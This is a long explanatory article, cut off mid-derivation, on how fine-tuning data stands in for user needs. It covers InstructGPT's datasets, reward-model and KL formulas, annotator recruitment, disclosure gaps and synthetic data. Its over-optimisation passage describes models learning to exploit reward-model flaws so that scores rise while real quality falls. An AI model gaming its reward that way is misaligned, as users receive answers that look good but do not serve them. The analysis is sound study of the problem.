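# Fine-tuning datasets as proxies for what language model users want

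## What is a proxy objective, and how does a dataset become one?

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, after the model has learned the general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Developers use it to change how a model behaves, most visibly to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. The dataset may hold example answers, records of which of two answers somebody preferred, or requests with a rule for scoring the model's replies. Developers want a model that its users find useful, but nobody can write usefulness down as a formula or measure it while training runs. The dataset stands in for it, so how useful the model becomes depends heavily on how closely the dataset resembles what users need.

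### What pretraining leaves out

Pretraining comes first. The developer cuts a large collection of text, mostly web pages, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it gives a high probability to each token in light of the tokens before it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a text $s$ with $k$ tokens as a product:

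$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $s_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$. A token adds 0 to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

The formula has no term for a reader. A model does well on it by continuing web pages the way they usually continue, and a question on a web page is often part of a list of questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on fine-tuning, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", to which a base model (one with pretraining only) might add "What is the capital of Germany?" and continue from there. The book also includes a real continuation by Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. After the words "The president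 of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, answered in two sentences, giving the same name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

This mismatch was the starting point for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 and the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making a model larger does not by itself fix this. In their tests, the annotators they paid to write and rank answers preferred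 the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### The proxy objective

Developers cannot train a model directly on the right objective, something like "be useful to the person asking", because no program can compute it. Schulman (2023) described the usual workaround in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML. When people care about a true objective that they cannot easily compute or estimate, they construct a proxy objective, an approximation that is valid locally, and optimise that instead.

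A proxy objective tracks what people want only locally, for answers similar to those it was built from. Suppose annotators have compared thousands of answers, all from one model, and somebody has fitted a scoring formula to their choices. For answers that resemble the ones they saw, the score carries information about what people like. The formula will also score kinds of answers that no annotator saw, but there is no evidence that those scores reflect what people like. Training a model against the score changes its answers, so the model can start producing answers for which the score is no longer a good proxy.

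Schulman applied the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind InstructGPT. In RLHF, people judge answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and the language model is then trained to get higher scores. He described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. Nathan Lambert, reporting on the talk in Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, traced the central substitution to the assumption that paid annotators' ratings in a controlled setting mirror what downstream users want. The training code doesn't state or check this assumption.

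Researchers disagree about how pessimistic to be about such gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats divergence between proxy and target as something to measure case by case, since the target can improve, stagnate or worsen as the proxy improves. Lambert holds, in his course slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, that optimising a proxy hard enough always breaks it. These positions are closer than they sound, because Lambert's claim still allows the proxy and the goal to improve together through a long period of optimisation, and the practical question is how long that period lasts.

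### Example answers, comparisons and bare prompts

InstructGPT is the clearest example of data taking the place of the goal, because Ouyang and colleagues built a separate dataset for each of three training steps and published the size of each dataset.

The dataset for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had about 13,000 training prompts, each with an example answer that an annotator had written. Many of the prompts came from customers using earlier models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Annotators wrote the rest because the team needed instructions, which people rarely sent to GPT-3 because it could not follow them. The annotators invented arbitrary tasks, wrote an instruction along with several worked examples, or wrote prompts to fit the uses that applicants had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's service.

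For the reward model, the team collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Annotators ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt instead of writing their own. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The whole dataset therefore contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

A single comparison shows which answer a person preferred, but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. Someone asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer, more polite and more hedged. A model fitted to many such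 comparisons has to infer people's reasons from patterns across them, and it may learn to favor length or hedging as easily as accuracy.

The last dataset, for reinforcement learning, had about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and no human labels. During this step, the model writes answers to the prompts and the reward model scores them. The prompts therefore determine which requests the model practises on. If the dataset has no requests for cover letters, the model gets no practice writing them, however good the scoring is.

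Developers have since found another use for bare prompts. When a program can check the answer to a request, as with a mathematics problem that has a known result, the developer can score the answer with that check instead of a reward model. Lambert and his colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when they made Tülu 3 in 2024. The two recipes compare as follows, based on the figures in Ouyang and colleagues and Lambert.

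| Data | What one record holds | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | A prompt and an answer to imitate | About 13,000 prompts, answers by annotators | About 1 million examples, mostly synthetic |
| Comparisons | A prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one | About 33,000 prompts with 4 to 9 ranked answers each | About 1 million pairs |
| Bare prompts | A prompt only | About 31,000, with a reward model as scorer | About 10,000, with an automatic check as scorer |

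Training recipes have grown more elaborate since then. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through two rounds of training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning. Several 2026 models, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, were made by training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one. These recipes still rely mainly on example answers and on prompts without answers, for which a scorer grades the model's responses. The source of the example answers has changed more, and by the time of Tülu 3 they came mainly from other language models.

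A second sort of unlabelled data is plain text from the field where the model will work, such as a law firm's old contracts. The developer continues pretraining on it with the same next-token loss as before. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, a doctoral thesis at University College London, developed versions of this continued pretraining for cases where labelled examples are scarce, and found that they did better than the leading methods for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. Many of the tests used small models and tasks with a fixed set of right labels, with as few as 16 labelled examples per label, so the result provides little evidence about chat. Raw text is a weak proxy for what users want, because contracts contain the vocabulary and habits of contract lawyers but don't show what a client would ask about them or what reply would help.

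### The loss functions

To become a training target, each dataset needs a formula that turns it into a number. For example answers the formula is nearly the pretraining loss again. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the annotator's answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, whose probabilities now go by the name of a policy, the loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

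Lecture slides from McGill University give the same expression without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise, and equate the method with imitation learning. The sum includes only the tokens of the answer. Lambert explains that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to write replies, not users' questions.

Imitation is a crude proxy for helpfulness. If the annotator wrote "Paris is the capital of France", training penalizes a model for giving more probability to "The capital of France is Paris". Probability placed on a harmless synonym raises the loss as much as the same probability placed on a factual error. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, in the sense that the loss on held-out examples stopped improving. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because human ratings and reward-model scores kept rising. The held-out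 loss no longer tracked what people liked, and the team could see this only because it had another measure.

Comparisons call for a different formula, because the data contains no target text. The usual choice goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's work on paired comparisons in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden strength, a positive number $p$, and that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ may be any number, and divide top and bottom by the winner's strength. The probability that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$ becomes

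$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, learns the scores by making the choices in the dataset $D$ as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

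where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. If the reward model puts the annotator's favourite one point ahead, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if it puts the favourite one point behind, 1.31. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, whose final layer they replaced so that it returned one number in place of a next token. They also averaged over all the pairs from one ranking at once. When they shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

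The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by giving the annotators' own written answers an average score of 0. Because only differences matter, a comparison between two good answers can look identical in the data to a comparison between two useless ones. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, and Liu and colleagues single out this assumption as a source of bias when annotators differ.

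In the final step the reward model's score becomes the target. The developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\rho$ is the mix of prompts, and the 31,000 unlabelled prompts are used here. The left-hand term is the average score of the model's own answers. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The penalty uses the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The developer picks $\beta$ to set the strength of the penalty.

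The penalty expresses Schulman's "locally" mathematically by keeping the model near the answers the reward model was trained on. How much it restrains the model depends heavily on $\beta$. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. So if one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$, so at the lower value a small quirk in the reward model can dominate the output.

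No one can compute that solution directly, because it would mean scoring every possible answer. Ouyang and colleagues instead trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps towards the higher-scoring ones. They added a term for ordinary pretraining to the objective after the model got worse at some standard language tasks.

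*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which rearranges the exact solution to express an answer's score as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so the language model's probabilities can serve as the reward model. The developer can then train on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

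### One cover letter, link by link

Suppose a nurse is applying for an office job at a clinic and asks a chatbot for advice on her cover letter. Good advice would improve her chance of getting a job that suits her. It might be to cut the letter by half and lead with the two years she ran the ward's schedule, or to apply somewhere else. She would learn the result weeks later, if at all, and it would also depend on the other applicants.

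The reply she would approve of is different from the one that would serve her best, because she misjudges her own interest. She has not seen the applications that hiring managers reject, so she may prefer a reply that calls her draft strong and fixes two commas to one that tells her to start again.

In training, however, an annotator decides what to approve. The annotator sees the request and maybe the draft, doesn't know about the nurse's three earlier rejections, and works from written guidelines. The resulting error is a mismatch of judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators could misread what a user intended, because the annotators had not written the prompts. They told annotators to infer the intention as best they could and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear.

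Even a perfect annotator can judge only a limited number of cover letters, so the dataset will have sampling error. Requests to rewrite a text made up 6.6% of customer prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, or at most about 2,200 prompts, and cover letters can only have been a small fraction of those. Chance also decides which annotator sees which pair of responses. Training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so many pairs would have received the opposite label from a different annotator.

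Next, a reward model has to use the sample to score new letters. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, uses two terms from Schulman's talk for what can go wrong. Approximation error means that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, whatever data it is trained on. Estimation error means that it has overfitted its training sample. If annotators happened to favour letters with a confident opening line, the reward model may score letters on that line and ignore whether their claims fit the applicant.

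InstructGPT gives some idea of the size of these errors. In one experiment the team trained reward models on four fifths of the annotators at a time. The models predicted those annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining annotators' choices with 69.6%. That small drop suggests the scores were not tied to particular individuals. The 28% error rate is harder to interpret, because some of it comes from disagreement between annotators that no score could predict. If annotators are interchangeable and agree 72.6% of the time on similar pairs, the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if all the disagreement comes from pairs where each annotator's choice is a coin toss, and 84% if the disagreement is spread evenly over every pair. The reward models may therefore have been close to the best possible accuracy or about eleven points below it.

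Accuracy of this kind measures agreement with annotators' choices. According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), the true reward function representing human preference is generally unavailable, so a learned one has to replace it. Lambert's slides describe reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy".

Finally, the language model trains against the score, which introduces optimisation error. Training may stop short of the best-scoring behaviour, or the model may learn to give answers that score well because of a flaw in the reward model. In the second case, every applicant gets the confident opening line, including the nurse. Past a certain point, further training against the score lowers the real quality of the answers while the score still rises, which is called over-optimisation.

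Errors at different links need different remedies. More comparisons reduce sampling and estimation error, and a larger reward model may reduce approximation error. Neither reduces the mismatch between annotator and user, or between what the nurse likes and what gets her the job, because the dataset contains no information about either mismatch. A developer can therefore reduce every measurable error and leave the largest one unchanged. Errors can also partly offset each other. An annotator who has hired people may mark down a flattering reply that the nurse would have liked, which partly corrects the nurse's mistake. According to Lambert, it is still an open research question which link causes which of the failures that users notice.

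### Why developers settle for a proxy

The rules of a board game determine who wins, so they supply an objective reward. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, contrasted this with summarising an article, and asked how anyone would reward that objectively, in a comment that the blogger Willison (2024) reproduced. He called the reward model a "vibe check" because it measures what looks good to people, not whether a problem has been solved. He also thought that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Verifiable rewards have since provided a more objective measure for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. They have helped much less with tasks such as writing a cover letter, and even in mathematics, checking the final result doesn't measure whether the explanation would help a student.

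Speed is another reason, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries during training. If a person took five minutes to score each answer, scoring one answer for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would take about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The model would have changed long before the scores came back. A reward model computes the scores instead, so training doesn't have to wait for a person.

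Data is also expensive. Lambert recalls that in 2023 many groups working on open models abandoned RLHF partly because they could not afford data budgets of roughly $100,000 to $1 million. Such a budget buys more comparisons than written answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a person can often judge between two replies far more easily than write an ideal one from scratch, and Interconnects quotes Schulman giving this as one of the core reasons for RLHF's surprising success. Comparisons also let annotators steer a model towards answers better than any they could have written, which imitation cannot do. However, each comparison gives the model much less to learn from, since choosing between two cover letters is a single decision and writing one involves hundreds.

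Judged by annotators' ratings, the substitution worked. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples. A second group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models in much the same way. These results are good evidence that the training captured annotators' preferences, but weaker evidence that it captured what customers wanted, because the main evaluation relied on annotators' ratings and did not ask the customers who had written the prompts.

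## Who chooses the data?

OpenAI's customers helped shape InstructGPT because their logged requests supplied most of the prompts on which annotators compared answers, although the customers did not rate the model in its main evaluation. Making a fine-tuning dataset involves separate decisions about what the model should aim at, which requests to include, who will write or judge the answers, what instructions those people get, which records to discard, and in what proportions to mix the rest. "Curator" is a convenient word for anyone who makes one of these decisions, but it can suggest that a single person is in charge, which is rarely true.

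### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

OpenAI's researchers decided that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, criteria they took from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were fitting the model partly to their own preferences, and so by proxy to OpenAI's.

Annotators and customers wrote different shares of the prompts in each dataset. Annotators wrote 89% of the training prompts that came with example answers (11,295 of 12,725), although this count includes multiple prompts that the team built from the same instruction by varying the worked examples. Customers wrote 80% of the prompts used for comparisons and all of those used for reinforcement learning. The researchers removed near-duplicates and prompts containing personal information, and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user. They took customer prompts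 only from the Playground, not from customers' finished products.

For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the employees' networks. The customers' interests could also differ from those of the people using their products. For example, a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

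OpenAI recruited annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to get some variety among annotators. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

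The screening test favoured people who already judged answers much as the researchers did. That may have mattered less than it seems, since the second group of annotators took no such test and produced much the same rankings. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the comparison cannot show what people outside that pool would have preferred.

Nineteen of the contractors, roughly half the team, answered a voluntary survey. About 74% were under 35 and 89% had a university degree. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, though with so few respondents, 22% is only about four people.

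The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions, revised them during the project and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they mostly reversed that order, because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. Training on the reversed order would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. In the evaluation guide, they told annotators to decide borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

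A single instruction to annotators can shape a model's general behavior. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning that an answer admits what it cannot know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and discussed the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin before saying that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction was partly to blame for this hedging, but they did not test this by collecting data under different instructions, so it remains a plausible guess.

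For each SFT model, the researchers kept the checkpoint, or saved copy, whose answers got the best reward-model score. The annotators' recorded preferences therefore also determined how long the model was trained to imitate example answers.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model about any text-based task they liked and choose the better of two replies at each turn. The same people therefore wrote the prompts and judged the replies. The researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let the workers interpret both words as they saw fit.

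The developers still made choices that shaped the data. They replaced the models in the chat window roughly every week, which changed the replies workers could choose between. For the harmlessness data, they asked workers to provoke bad behaviour and then pick the more harmful reply, so those conversations became more harmful as they went on. Bai and colleagues later thought this method was good for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

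*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how AI companies document their fine-tuning, summarises how Anthropic recruited these workers. The company started with US-based workers who held "master" status on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It selected the most prolific and did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Later it added workers from Upwork. The group was 68% white and almost evenly split between men and women. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Selecting for output differs greatly from OpenAI's policy because it gives the most influence to whoever works fastest or longest.

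For a related project, Anthropic paid 324 people in the US to attack its models in conversation. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Two thirds of the workers had a college degree, compared with one third of the US population. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to at least $15 to $19 an hour.

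Conversations for LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, came from 106 unpaid volunteers (counting repeat participants more than once) and 20 crowdworkers. *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that the crowdworkers, who were disproportionately aged 25 to 34, might not reflect the model's users.

### What companies disclose

These early papers are unusually detailed. Chalkidis read the public documents on six model families from five companies, covering about three years, and asked ten questions about each family. He asked what the aims were, who set them, and which took priority when they conflicted. He asked how annotators recorded their judgements, how the company hired and prepared them, and where the prompts came from. He also asked whether the company filtered the data, how much it collected, how it used the data in training, and whether it published any. He graded each answer from 0, for no information,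 to 4, for meeting the standard of open science.

On four of the questions, the documents contain the following.

| Family | Who sets the aims | Which aim wins a conflict | Who annotates | Where prompts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Researchers, for the company | Helpfulness in training, the others in evaluation (2022); nothing since | About 40 contractors (2022); nothing since | Mainly customers (2022); nothing since |
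| Claude (Anthropic) | Developers, following Askell and colleagues | No rule for annotators; developers reweighted the data afterwards | US crowdworkers (2022); later, workers from unnamed platforms | Annotators (2022); nothing since |
| Gemini (Google) | No clear statement | "Particular focus on safety", with no method | Diversity considered for some tasks; no numbers | Vague reference to safety policies and use cases |
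| Llama (Meta) | Nothing | Harmlessness for example answers (Llama 2); later, experiments with the mixture | People who passed several tests (Llama 2); no numbers or backgrounds | Annotators (Llama 2); later, selection with the help of models |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A tagging tool that looks for varied, complex instructions (Qwen 2) |

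By this measure, only GPT, Claude and Llama ever had high-quality documentation, and only for early models. Anthropic was the only company to publish preference data, about 160,000 comparisons. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found nothing about the annotators or how OpenAI selected prompts. Companies disclose more about the behavior they want from a model than about how they produced it. All six families keep some version of Askell's three criteria (helpful, honest and harmless), but the reports seldom explain how an annotator should choose between a useful answer and a safe one.

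Chalkidis suggests that the decline happened because companies want to protect their advantage over competitors, their newer reports focus on reasoning and tool use, and there may be little new to say about human feedback as models write more of the data. He graded documents, so a low mark doesn't show that a company did the work carelessly. A few of his readings need correcting. He places 53% of InstructGPT's annotators in Southeast Asia, but that is the share of the 19 survey respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. He also asks how customers could have compared answers without guidelines, but customers supplied only the prompts. These errors don't affect the trend, which is clear from how little the later documents contain.

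Academic researchers have less to hide from competitors, but they also leave out many details about how their data was annotated. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main language-technology conferences and one journal. The papers gave the recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks, the annotators' expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%. They released the guidelines telling annotators what to do for only 34.1% of tasks, reported language proficiency for 24.0% and described training for 18.7%.

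Reporting improved until about 2021 and then levelled off, even though the conferences introduced a checklist covering it in 2022. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models left out more than papers that built datasets. These omissions matter because the evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these figures. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, it matched the agreed labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%). Some categories were hard for both people and the model to code because the papers were vague. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching for words such as "human evaluation", so the true rates across the field may be lower.

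### From crowdwork to paid specialists

Start-ups now pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to models, a trade that The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls both a bonanza and bleak. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) attributes the change to the limits of annotators' ratings, which had made chatbots good at sounding clever but left them too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. It can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, so AI companies began to pay professionals to write down what good work looks like in their fields.

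Mercor is the best-documented supplier. It began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking for experts. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It has advertised for astronomers, comedians, investment bankers and poets.

凤凰网 describes the work of one contractor, a former journalist and content marketer who goes by Katya. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of the criteria it met. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or for what purpose. The project stopped after two days. On her next project,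 she graded real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

The pay depends heavily on the profession. Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* found Mercor offering doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150. An average AI trainer earns about $31 an hour, according to salary data compiled by Mercor, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Some workers on LinkedIn describe wages close to €3. The high figures are mostly rates advertised by a company that needs applicants. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* warns that many social media advertisements for such work are probably too good to be true.

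Specialists can catch errors that a crowdworker would miss, and a doctor who writes out the criteria for a good diagnosis gives the developer information that a preference alone does not contain. But the prompts specialists write may be unlike ordinary requests. Dagens PS describes experts writing clinical cases and legal questions hard enough to make the model fail, then correcting its answer. A dataset built this way contains many difficult problems, whether or not users often ask about them.

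Working conditions affect the data too. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist said that a client had sharply cut the time for each task and that she lost pay for assignments that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. These conditions very likely affected how carefully people checked answers. Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some doing it. If contractors do this undetected, the dataset records a model's judgement as a person's.

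Very little is public about the guidelines these specialists follow. Outsiders can read InstructGPT's instructions from 2022 but have no comparable document for Katya's projects. The documents for recent Claude models state that outside platforms engage and manage the data workers, so vendors now help choose the annotators.

### When a model is the curator

Developers also openly use models to do the annotators' work of writing and judging answers. Meta reported that models generated most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data. For Qwen 2, Alibaba had the model produce several answers to a prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a preference pair. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model produces training data according to a written list of principles.

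If a stronger model, the teacher, writes the example answers, its habits reach the new model through the loss function. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Without the division by answer length, the SFT loss averages to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and training the new model cannot change it. Training can only shrink the KL term, which reaches zero when the new model matches the teacher. Nothing in the formula separates the teacher's accuracy from its mannerisms. If the teacher restates the question at the start of half its answers, a model that fits the data perfectly will too.

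A judge can make the habit more common. If it keeps answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the remaining answers follow a distribution proportional to $q(y\mid x)\,a(y)$. Suppose half of the teacher's answers restate the question, and the judge keeps 80% of those and 40% of the others. Out of 100 answers, 40 with the habit and 20 without it remain, so the habit now appears in two thirds of the dataset, even if no person likes it.

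Developers can filter out unwanted habits, as Meta did when it removed Llama 3 training examples with excessive emojis or apologies. A written list of principles also helps because people can read and revise it, while the values in thousands of human comparisons stay implicit. Both remedies address only what the developer has noticed or thought to write down.

### Open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its models and the data used to train them. It released the data for Tülu 3, about a million mostly synthetic examples, and later did the same for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) separately describes the supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for two versions of the model, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Anyone can look up which prompts and answers went into the instruction data, which Chalkidis could seldom determine for the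 commercial models.

Publication also lets people reuse a dataset or change one part of it. For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a model with a different internal architecture from Olmo 3, the developers trained the direct-answer version on the same example answers and preference pairs as Olmo 3. For the reasoning version, they added examples of tool use. The prompts for these came from Olmo 3's instruction data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of the new reasoning, apart from the examples on web search. The developers report that they repeated each new example three times to give it more weight.

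The record shows that GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning, but not which annotators, instructions and filters shaped how that model reasons, because OpenAI has published so little about them. An open dataset can therefore reflect choices made in building a closed one.

### Editorial judgement or private decision

Companies have a good argument for curating data. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that no one can train a system to suit everyone's preferences, so somebody has to choose. Removing personal details or near-duplicates is uncontroversial. Annotators without guidance don't produce neutral data. In 2022, Anthropic left the choice to its workers by giving them loose instructions, and the way it recruited them gave the busiest workers the most influence.

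Chalkidis objects that companies set the aims internally, around what makes a usable and safe product, with no outside body taking part. He calls the result "corporate alignment". Askell and colleagues had chosen helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness partly because the words were simple and memorable, yet four years later the industry had hardly moved beyond them. Some developers once shared Chalkidis's concern. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not decide such questions, and raised the possibility of an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise.

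Both sides can accept that someone must select the data. They disagree about whether a company may do so in private when its model answers questions for a large public. The comparison with editors is weakest here, because readers can compare one encyclopedia with another, while a chatbot's user sees one answer at a time and never sees the alternatives that annotators rejected. Companies could fix part of this problem by publishing their guidelines and describing their annotators, though this would somewhat weaken their competitive position. Such disclosure would not settle who should choose the data, since the Allen Institute's staff choose Olmo's data just as OpenAI's staff choose theirs, although outsiders can inspect and replace the institute's choices.

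Chalkidis cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers working with Anthropic trained a model on principles from members of the public. The model showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on the company's own principles. About 1,000 people took part, far more than the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT, but all were adults in the United States.

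## Whose preferences does a pooled dataset record?

A developer who recruits annotators from many countries, or asks the public to write a model's principles, still has to combine what those people say. A standard reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who asks the question. Developers therefore usually pool all the comparisons into one dataset and train on them without using any record of who made each choice. When annotators disagree, the training objective can favour the majority by much more than its share of the votes.

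### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. A is a long reply with headings and B is two sentences. Sixty people prefer A and forty prefer B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals the observed share, so

$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)=0.6\quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

At this point the split survives, because anyone can get back from a gap of 0.41 to 60%.

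The split disappears when the language model trains against the score. At the optimum, training multiplies A's odds against B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1, then

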